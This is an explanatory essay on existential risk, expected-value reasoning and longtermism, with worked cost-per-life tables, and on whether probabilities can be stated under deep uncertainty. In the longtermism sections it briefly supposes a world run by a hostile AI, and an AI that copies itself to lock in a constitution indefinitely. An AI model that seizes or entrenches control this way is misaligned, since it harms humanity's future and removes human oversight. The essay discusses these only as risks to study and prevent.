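# Using probabilities and long-term utilitarian arguments to judge existential risks under deep uncertainty

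## What existential risk, expected value and deep uncertainty mean

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or that it will survive but permanently lose most of its potential. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes pose such risks, and many researchers would add nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. No such catastrophe has ever happened, which makes these risks hard to measure. Even so, people who want more spent on prevention often multiply the probability of catastrophe, or the amount by which some action would lower it, by the value of what humanity would lose. Some of them count only people now alive, while others count every generation that could follow and arrive at enormous totals. Critics object to the probabilities, to the values, or to multiplying them at all.

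### Extinction and other permanent losses

The usual definition of an existential risk comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It is a risk that could cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs down, so the word "premature" is needed because the catastrophe would be dying out early. The definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just *Homo sapiens*, because neither Bostrom nor Greaves would call it a disaster if our descendants evolved into another species with lives as good as ours or better.

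Defining existential risk as the risk of extinction would leave out outcomes that humanity survives but that look about as bad. Greaves describes three: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to take permanent control of the world, and a change in climate that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Bostrom sorts existential risks by their relation to "technological maturity", his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation), reach it in an irreparably bad form (flawed realization), or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects (subsequent ruination).

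The wider definition is harder to apply. Nobody living under a world dictatorship could be certain that it would last for ever, so Greaves considers defining a catastrophe by the value people should expect to lose, given their evidence, instead of the value actually lost. The wider definition also depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having. Two people could agree on every fact about a civilisation that had stopped advancing and still disagree about whether anything terrible had happened. Extinction is easy to recognise, and most of the arithmetic in this debate concerns it.

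### What a probability of extinction could mean

Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction this century at 1 per cent. On one reading, a probability is a frequency, meaning the share of cases in some group (the reference class) in which the event occurred. Insurers estimate the risk of house fires this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes two well-known difficulties. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin, so we learn little about single events from frequencies. Most things also belong to many classes, so a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether we count him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

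Both difficulties apply to extinction. Humanity can die out only once, and a forecaster could use mammal species, new technologies or past prophecies of doom as the reference class and get a different answer from each. Frequencies do help with natural hazards. Bostrom observes that humanity has survived these for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the record of asteroid impacts and similar events suggests a very small chance of extinction from them in any one century. We have no comparable record of survival for technologies that did not exist until recently.

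People who state a probability of extinction usually mean a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers often explain credences through betting. A person whose credence in rain is 0.3 regards 30 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The person doesn't have to place the bet, so someone can have a credence about extinction even though it is a poor subject for an actual wager.

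A person's credences have to be consistent with one another. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many take the possibility of one as a sign that the credences are irrational. But the test is weak, because a person who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and a person who puts it at one in two can both pass.

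Bostrom therefore asks for more than consistency. He takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence now available. In this sense, an empty cave is unsafe for a traveller who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Bostrom adds that a probability may be hard to quantify without being negligible, which is surely right, but it need not be large either. Much of the later argument is about whether the evidence on new technologies narrows the range of reasonable credences to something close to a single number.

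### Randomness, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from chance and some from not knowing enough. Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. You have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. Risk analysts call your uncertainty about which face will come up "aleatoric", because it comes from the randomness of the roll. Your uncertainty about what is on the other three faces is "epistemic", because it comes from ignorance. Looking at those faces would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but the roll would still be just as random.

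Suppose three faces of a die are visible and one of them has a star. The probability of rolling a star is 1/6 if the three hidden faces are all blank and 4/6 if they all have stars. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will reasonably answer 1/3, but so will someone who has examined every face of a die and found two stars. A person who hears only "1/3" cannot tell which of these it is based on. Lohn argues that forecasts of catastrophe from AI mostly concern unknowns like the hidden faces. Analysts can collect statistics on computer network intrusions because these are common, but they have no comparable record for a new kind of disaster.

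Economists have long made a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Writers on existential risk use "risk" to mean the possibility of something bad, and most of what they discuss is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

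Knight wrote that when only one case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because a person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and treats it as any other probability. He attached reservations to this, and it is partly a remark about how people behave. Still, he did not go as far as readers who sometimes take his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty to show that probabilities have no place in unique decisions. His remark leaves room for someone who thinks that a decision about extinction needs a number even though no table of past extinctions can supply one.

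"Deep uncertainty" is a more recent and broader term. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the American research organisation RAND applies it to situations where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities within the model, or the value of the outcomes. Disagreement is enough, even if each person feels sure of their own view. For example, two analysts might share a model of how a pandemic spreads and agree on the probability that it kills everyone, but disagree about whether the loss of unborn generations makes the outcome worse. Further study of viruses would not settle this disagreement. Analysts have developed several methods for these conditions, including imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief with a set of numbers instead of a single number.

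### Expected value and an invented programme

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has *n* possible outcomes, with values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

A lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of paying $100, a 20 per cent chance of paying $200 and a 30 per cent chance of paying $300 has an expected value of $50 + $40 + $90, or $180. That is roughly the average a buyer would receive per ticket over a great many tickets, although no single ticket pays $180.

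According to expected utility theory, the leading theory of rational choice, people should prefer the action with the highest expected value, where "utility" measures how good each outcome is. The theory needs a number for the value of every outcome, a number for the probability of every event, and a rule that combines them (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). Critics can reject any one of these and keep the others. Some doubt that all goods fit on one finite scale, some doubt that every belief corresponds to a precise probability, and some accept both sets of numbers but think it rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

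A hypothetical programme costs 10 billion dollars and lowers the chance of human extinction this century by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Multiplying 8.2 billion by 1/10,000 gives 820,000 expected lives saved, at a cost of about 12,200 dollars each. The next two rows of the table change only the size of the reduction in risk.

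| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) | 820,000 | $12,200 |
| 100 times smaller (1 in 1 million) | 8,200 | $1.22 million |
| 10,000 times smaller (1 in 100 million) | 82 | $122 million |

The figure of 820,000 expected lives is an average over possible outcomes. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the programme makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. The calculation also simplifies a good deal by counting a 90-year-old and a newborn as one life each and by holding the population at today's level for the whole century, although the Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

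These simplifications matter much less than the uncertainty about the first column, the size of the cut. There are good data for the population. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for the same month, a difference of about 1 per cent. But nobody can run the century ten thousand times with the programme and ten thousand times without it, so a funder might have no direct way of telling which row describes the programme on offer. This matters because the programme looks like a bargain in the first row and a very expensive way to save lives in the last.

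The table leaves out the initial chance of extinction because that chance does not affect the expected number of lives saved. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without the programme, *d* the amount by which the programme lowers it and *N* the number of people. Expected deaths from extinction are *pN* without the programme and (*p* − *d*)*N* with it, so the programme saves *dN* expected lives whatever the value of *p*. Lowering the risk from 20 per cent to 19.99 per cent therefore saves as many expected lives as lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

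Public argument tends to be about the level of risk, so it is easy to forget that a project's value depends on how much it reduces that risk. A person may be convinced that extinction is quite likely and still have no reason to fund a project that would not make it less likely. The level does matter indirectly, because it limits the possible reduction. No programme can take 0.01 percentage points off a risk of 0.001 points. The level also matters if a programme removes a fixed share of the risk. A reduction of one part in a thousand is 0.01 points when the risk is 10 per cent, but 0.001 points when the risk is 1 per cent. The fixed share is itself an assumption about the programme, and it needs evidence. The cancellation of *p* also assumes that survival is worth the same at every level of risk, which is reasonable for people now alive but less obviously so for generations who would face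 further dangers later.

### Whose lives enter the sum

The programme's 820,000 expected lives all belong to people who already exist. Total utilitarianism would add many more, because it ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, whoever has that wellbeing and whenever they live. In an example from *Population Ethics*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, a world of 100 people at wellbeing level 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, because each contains 1,000 units. A new happy life therefore improves the world as much as an equal gain to an existing person, and the loss from extinction includes the wellbeing of everyone who would have been born. This reasoning provides much of the support for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Total utilitarianism also implies that for any world of very happy people, there is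 a better one in which a vast population has lives barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, survival is good only if future wellbeing outweighs future suffering, and Greaves notes that some writers think it would not, because of the harm humans do to other animals.

A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, usually those who already exist. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In a common version, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and things could not have gone better for a person who is never born. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill 8.2 billion people, but the absence of later generations would not add to the harm. Applied strictly,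 the view also implies that creating a life of unrelieved misery does not make the world worse, which few people accept. Greaves cautions that the implications of a person-affecting approach for extinction are less clear than they may seem.

A total utilitarian and someone with a person-affecting view could thus agree on every probability in the table and still disagree enormously about what the programme is worth. Two people who agree about the value of future lives could disagree just as much if one considers the cut of 1 in 10,000 an estimate and the other considers it a guess. The debate comes down to whether numbers like these should guide what people and governments do, and whether the lives of people in the far future belong in the calculation.

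## The utilitarian case for putting the far future first

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

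With today's population of 8.2 billion, the smaller war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the larger one only 82 million more. But the survivors of the smaller war could have descendants. Parfit noted that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, we would be less than half a second into it. His comparison assumes that the survivors recover. Bostrom, who quotes the passage, thinks people would probably rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse. If they never did, the smaller war would be an existential catastrophe too, and the difference in how bad the two wars are would be much smaller.

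### Why Bostrom ranks safety above speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended this reasoning to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If 10 billion people could live around each star, every century of delay in settling them would prevent 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion per second. The loss would be far greater if computers could run conscious minds. A star's energy might power 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain needs at most about 10¹⁷, so all the stars together could support 10³⁸ lives per century.

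Bostrom concluded that safety matters much more than speed, although these figures seem to favour the fastest possible technological progress. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. Arriving 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of it, and raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would gain as much. A percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, or more if the future is longer. A ten-year delay would lose only as much as a millionth of a percentage point of extra risk. Since nobody can hasten or delay settlement by more than some years or decades, Bostrom thought that even a slight effect on the probability of success would outweigh any effect on its date.

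The astronomical waste argument assumes that delaying progress does not itself add to existential risk. That assumption could be wrong if a decade's delay meant another decade of exposure to nuclear war. A total utilitarian could then favour faster progress, but only because it was safer.

Bostrom reached a different answer for a person-affecting utilitarian. If nobody now alive will benefit from space settlement, each living person would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. He considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, and therefore very important but not overriding. If medicine might let some living people survive long enough to benefit, they have a strong interest in faster progress, because otherwise they will die of old age. They would have to weigh that interest against the risk of extinction, a trade-off Bostrom revisited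 in a 2026 paper.

### The argument in seven premises

Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), set out the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill tried to show in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that many of them could be relaxed. The two arguments differ in detail, but both need something close to the following assumptions.

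1. Empirical: humanity or its descendants might survive for a very long time and in very large numbers.
2. Partly empirical, partly moral: their lives would on average be well worth living.
3. Moral: an additional good life makes the world better, even if nobody would have been worse off without it.
4. Moral: a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and the value of different lives and periods adds up.
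5. Empirical: people can do something now that changes the chance or the quality of this future by a meaningful amount, and the change will last.
6. Rational choice: the best option is the one with the highest expected value, even when most of that value comes from an unlikely outcome.
7. Moral: when the stakes are this high and the sacrifice is modest, people ought to choose one of the best options.

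The first six premises concern which actions would do the most good, so the seventh is needed to draw any conclusion about what people ought to do.

Beckstead defends the adding up in premise 4 with a thought experiment. World leaders decide that a system to deflect asteroids is worth its cost, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by a vast and happy civilisation from a region of space we can never reach. The leaders conclude that the universe has already contained plenty of value, so the system matters less than they thought. Beckstead finds this absurd and infers that the value of a good century doesn't depend on how many good centuries came before it.

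He borrows an example from Parfit to argue for equal treatment across time. Someone buries broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. If we discount wellbeing by 5 per cent a year, the earlier injury is more than a hundred times worse than the same injury a century later. That is hard to believe, and the longtermist case depends heavily on rejecting such discounting. At just 1 per cent, an endless future with a constant population would count for only about as much as a century at full weight. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate like this would defeat their argument. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could survive some discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill are clearly right if the discount is a fixed annual percentage.

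Premise 5 requires an effect that doesn't fade. Greaves and MacAskill look for what they call persistent states, conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time. Many critics think the effects of most other actions become negligible or unpredictable over the centuries.

### How many people there could be

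In the 2013 paper, Bostrom's most cautious estimate is 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each, based on a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. He estimates at least 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans spread across the reachable universe, and at least 10⁵⁴ for minds running on computers. Greaves and MacAskill use estimates by Toby Newberry, who multiplied the length of each possible future by the number of lives it could hold per century.

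| Where people live | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

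The million years in the first row is roughly how long a mammal species lasts. The later rows rest on much looser reasoning. Newberry's figure for biological humans in the Milky Way alone is about 10,000 times Bostrom's lower bound for the whole reachable universe, although both are meant to be conservative. The rows with digital minds also depend on whether computers can be conscious, which philosophers dispute.

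These are all estimates of how many people there could be. When we weight them by probability to get an expected number, the largest possible futures tend to account for most of it. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects 10¹⁴ future lives comes to think there is a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁸, the expected number rises about a hundredfold. Beckstead similarly allows a 1 per cent chance that our descendants last a billion years and, if they do, a 1 per cent chance that they settle other stars and last 100 trillion years. The expected length of civilisation is then 10 billion years, nearly all of it from a possibility to which he assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000.

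Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. Because many readers will distrust a case that depends on speculative space settlement, they also run their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the figure for an Earthbound humanity with no digital minds.

### The programme with future generations included

Counting 10¹⁶ future lives changes the results of the hypothetical 10-billion-dollar programme from the previous section as follows.

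| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 trillion | 1 cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 billion | $1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | $100 |
| 1 in 4 billion | 2.5 million | $4,000 |

A cut of 1 in 100 million costs 100 dollars per life when future people are included, compared with 122 million dollars when only living people counted. The last row shows where the programme breaks even with insecticide-treated bednets, one of the best-documented ways to save lives today. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that bednets save a life for about 4,000 dollars, so 10 billion dollars' worth would save 2.5 million people if the nets remained equally effective at that scale. The programme does better than bednets if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 4 billion. Even saving all 8.2 billion people now alive would be worth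 less than a cut of 1 in a million. With 10⁵² future lives, the size of the cut hardly matters as long as it is positive.

The calculation uses 10¹⁶ as the expected number of future lives if humanity survives this century, but Bostrom's figure was for how many lives the Earth could support. If humanity survived this century but had only a 1 per cent chance of reaching that number, and otherwise died out fairly soon, the expected number would be 10¹⁴ and every cost in the table would be a hundred times higher. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that realistic assumptions about later dangers reduce the value much further.

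### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

Greaves and MacAskill apply the same method to real causes. For asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, they use an estimated 1 in 150 million chance of a collision in the next century. They assume that such a collision would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would lower this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most 1.2 billion dollars. For pandemics, they use a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over a century, which spending 250 billion dollars on health systems would reduce by 1 per cent. For AI, they assume that the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction is at least 0.1 per cent, and that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

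| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

All three long-term causes beat bednets in the first two columns. In the last column only AI safety does, by a factor of 4,000, while pandemic preparedness falls just short. So anyone who sets aside space settlement and digital minds has to rely on AI safety to reach the longtermist conclusion, and it has the weakest evidence of the three causes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They reply that their figures are very cautious, and that the argument fails only if the smallest population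 is combined with unreasonably low estimates of both the risk and the rate of success. The asteroid figures have much better support, but they show a large benefit only if the future population is large.

The estimates also assume that few people are working on these problems. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10 per cent of its income on the best long-term projects.

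### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

If existential catastrophe is so much worse than anything else, a person trying to do good could simplify matters by focusing only on preventing it. Bostrom proposed this as a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Humanity can never remove every existential risk, so the worst case is always extinction, and Bostrom concluded that followers of maximin should live as if extinction were imminent.

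MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept that the far future matters most but think maxipok can lead people to make it worse. Let *p* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing and *k* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An action changes these to *p*′ and *k*′. Counting a catastrophe as zero, the gain in expected value is

(*p*′ − *p*)*k* + *p*′(*k*′ − *k*)

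Maxipok concerns only the first term, the change in the chance that humanity survives with its potential intact. In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent worse at every later time. If the future is worth 100 units, the government adds 1 unit through safety and subtracts 5 through lower quality, but anyone following maxipok would still create it.

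Bostrom proposed maxipok as a rule of thumb, not a rule without exceptions, so the example doesn't refute it. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons for expecting this, including that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually discover what is best and pursue it. They reply that future people, or a single immortal dictator, might learn what is good and not care. They add that different groups could divide up the stars, with some using their shares well and others badly, leaving a future of middling value.

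MacAskill and Assadi think people could lock in such a future quite soon. An advanced AI assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself and check the copies against the original, so the constitution might last indefinitely. They consider some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They want longtermists to work on any event where today's decisions could change the expected value of the future by a thousandth or more, such as the choice of legal rights for digital minds. Beckstead had already argued in 2013 for attention to smaller "trajectory changes", though he admitted that their effects are very hard to predict.

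A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that most lock-ins with foreseeable effects would leave a future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been. Such lock-ins would already count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition. This reply may defend maxipok in many cases, but not in the world government example, where the loss is 5 per cent. It also makes the rule harder to use, because we would have to know how good the best possible future is to recognise a catastrophe.

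### Moderate and strong longtermism

A person can give the far future great weight without putting it first. Someone who accepts longtermism in the moderate sense used in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) can also treat global poverty as a key priority. Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as a view about the most important decisions people now face, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits there than in the next hundred years or so.

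Greaves and MacAskill do not apply the strong view to everyday choices or to every government policy. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Even if asteroid detection is a better use of money than bednets, it doesn't follow that a health minister should judge every hospital by its effects in a million years. Greaves and MacAskill also name the weakest points in their case: the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of long-run effects, and the use of expected value when probabilities are tiny. A moderate longtermist could have doubts on all three points and still want much more spent on preventing extinction.

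### What a non-utilitarian could accept

Nobody has to be a utilitarian to accept the empirical premises. Some of the moral ones can also be weakened. Greaves and MacAskill argue that aversion to risk usually strengthens the case, because the projects they discuss prevent catastrophes. Premise 3, on the value of additional lives, matters less if the danger is a permanent dictatorship or a world run by a hostile AI. Such a world might have a vast population anyway, so people who see no loss in unborn generations could still want the lives in it to go better. (Strict person-affecting views resist even this, since different actions now would lead to different people being born.)

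Premise 7 is meant for people who believe in rights and duties as well as good consequences. Greaves and MacAskill limit it to cases where doing the most good breaks no serious moral constraint and requires comparatively minor sacrifices. They deny that it would justify atrocities for the sake of the future. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* describes the principle as extremely modest, because moderate defenders of moral constraints already accept that very high stakes can override those constraints.

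The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that this premise conflicts with some moral theories, which do not let small benefits to a great many people add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. A project that lowers extinction risk by 1 in a million improves any particular future person's prospects only slightly, whereas a bednet may save a child's life. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a soldier in the Second World War or a voter in an election also makes only a tiny difference to any other individual, but may still have a duty to act. They concede, however, that neither has to pass up the chance to save many identifiable people, and that this sacrifice is what makes the choice between bednets and the far future hard.

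Other reasons for preventing extinction don't involve adding up future wellbeing. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project, including the search for knowledge and a more just society, to which we owe some loyalty. Toby Ord, who puts existential risk over the next century at about one in six, offers several more in *The Precipice* (2020). A catastrophe would kill or harm people alive today. It would break what Edmund Burke called a partnership between generations, by destroying what our ancestors left us. Ord also thinks that a civilisation that gambles with its entire future lacks virtues such as prudence and patience, much as a reckless person does. And if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, our extinction would end the only part of it that can understand the rest or act for moral reasons.

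None of these grounds provides a number to replace 10¹⁶. Someone who accepts them has good reason to spend money on preventing extinction, but no reason to think that lowering its probability by 1 in 4 billion is worth as much as saving 2.5 million lives.

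## The case for stating a probability even when evidence is thin

A finance minister choosing between the 10-billion-dollar programme and new hospitals needs some idea of how likely extinction is, even if she cares only about people now alive. She has no past extinctions to count, so critics will object that any number she uses is made up. Defenders reply that she will act on some opinion about the risk whatever she chooses, and that a number is the clearest way to state it.

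### What "unlikely" leaves out

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) describes a hypothetical team of experts studying whether people could land on Mars by 2050. The experts have no formal model, but they find serious flaws in every planned rocket, and their leader reports that a landing is very unlikely. Nobody would object to that report, but "very unlikely" also describes a trip to Pluto by 2050 and a trip to the Andromeda Galaxy, which would break the known laws of physics. The leader could invent and explain more phrases to distinguish these cases, or she could just say "about 5 per cent". "Unlikely" could mean either 5 or 25 per cent, and a space agency might make different plans for each.

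People also read these words differently. Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) cites an exercise in which the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to such phrases, and their answers varied widely. Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. She observes that they too have called a risk "negligible" and favoured policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and she asks what range they have in mind.

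Another solution is to define the words with numbers. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability between 0 and 10 per cent, as Rowe and Beard (2018) explain in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. That works well enough for many climate questions, but it is far too coarse for extinction, since one in ten and one in a billion would both be "very unlikely".

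Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, however much evidence is behind it. He is replying to the many people who feel that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. He would give 50 per cent to heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on an unidentified process whose two results someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". He adds that anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him, which is fair, though a reader who sees the number in a headline can't do that.

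Alexander also holds that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50 per cent. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attacked this claim in a podcast episode, *contra scott alexander on probability* (2024), and it looks like a mistake. The unidentified process gets 50 per cent because its two results are labelled arbitrarily, which makes them interchangeable. That is not true of "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world", and someone who divided the possibilities into destruction, lasting damage and neither could just as well start at one third. This matters little in practice, because nobody is that ignorant. As Alexander points out, we know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own estimate is 20 per cent by 2100.

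### A Dutch book about pandemics

If someone's credences in rain and no rain add up to more than 1, and they bet accordingly, they will accept a set of bets that loses money whether or not it rains. This is the simplest case of the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey suggested in *Truth and Probability* (1926). This kind of inconsistency is harder to spot when people estimate a total risk and its parts separately.

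Suppose a man estimates the chance that a single pandemic will kill at least 100 million people in the next ten years. He gives 3 per cent to one with a natural origin, 2 per cent to one from a laboratory, and 4 per cent to one of either kind. A bookmaker sells him a $30 ticket that pays $1,000 if the natural pandemic happens and a $20 ticket that pays $1,000 if the laboratory one does. The man then sells the bookmaker a $40 ticket that pays $1,000 if either happens. The man considers all three prices fair.

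| | Natural pandemic | Laboratory pandemic | No such pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for two tickets, less $40 received | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Winnings on the tickets he bought | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Payout on the ticket he sold | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Result | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

He can avoid this by raising the total to 5 per cent or lowering one of the parts. Groups can make a similar mistake even if no member does. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) warn in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that a group's median probability of superintelligent AI, multiplied by its median probability that such AI would cause extinction, can differ substantially from its median probability that both will happen.

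Suppose a man values the same protection at $50 when he buys it in two pieces and at $40 when he sells it whole. A bookmaker who sells him the two pieces and buys back the whole gains $10 whatever happens. Mathematicians have proved that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms of probability but, with some restrictions on the bets, not from anyone whose prices obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the objections. The man could refuse to bet, or he might meet a foolish bookmaker who reverses all three bets and hands him a certain $10, so the prospect of a certain loss cannot by itself make his credences irrational. Ramsey took the underlying fault to be a kind of inconsistency, because the man puts two different values on the same protection, which is odd even if he never meets a bookmaker.

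The theorem is a weaker argument against someone who won't name the same price for buying and selling a bet. A woman who would pay at most $10 for the combined ticket, and would sell it for no less than $90, has no single credence and loses nothing to the bookmaker.

### Savage's theorem and its critics

The American statistician Leonard Savage tried in 1954 to derive probabilities from choices. For example, a woman might choose between a ticket that pays $1,000 if a pandemic happens and one that pays $1,000 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the pandemic ticket when four of the balls are red and the urn ticket when five are, her credence in a pandemic is apparently between 4 and 5 per cent, even if she has never thought of a number.

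Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy six axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities.

1. For any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and her preferences never run in a circle.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some circumstances, she ignores those circumstances when she chooses between them (the sure-thing principle).
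3. Her ranking of outcomes does not depend on the circumstances in which they occur.
4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
5. She is not indifferent between all acts.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she will still prefer it after we add a terrible outcome, provided that outcome is improbable enough.

The first axiom assumes much of what is in dispute. A person who has no idea whether one act is better or worse than another violates it. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that choosing a probability without information is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending to have enough information. The second axiom conflicts with choices that many people find reasonable. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, someone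 who gives up a certain prize for a gamble and wins nothing may feel worse than someone who never had a certain prize to give up. Ellsberg's puzzle about urns of unknown composition is also a problem for this axiom. Anyone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad will reject the sixth axiom.

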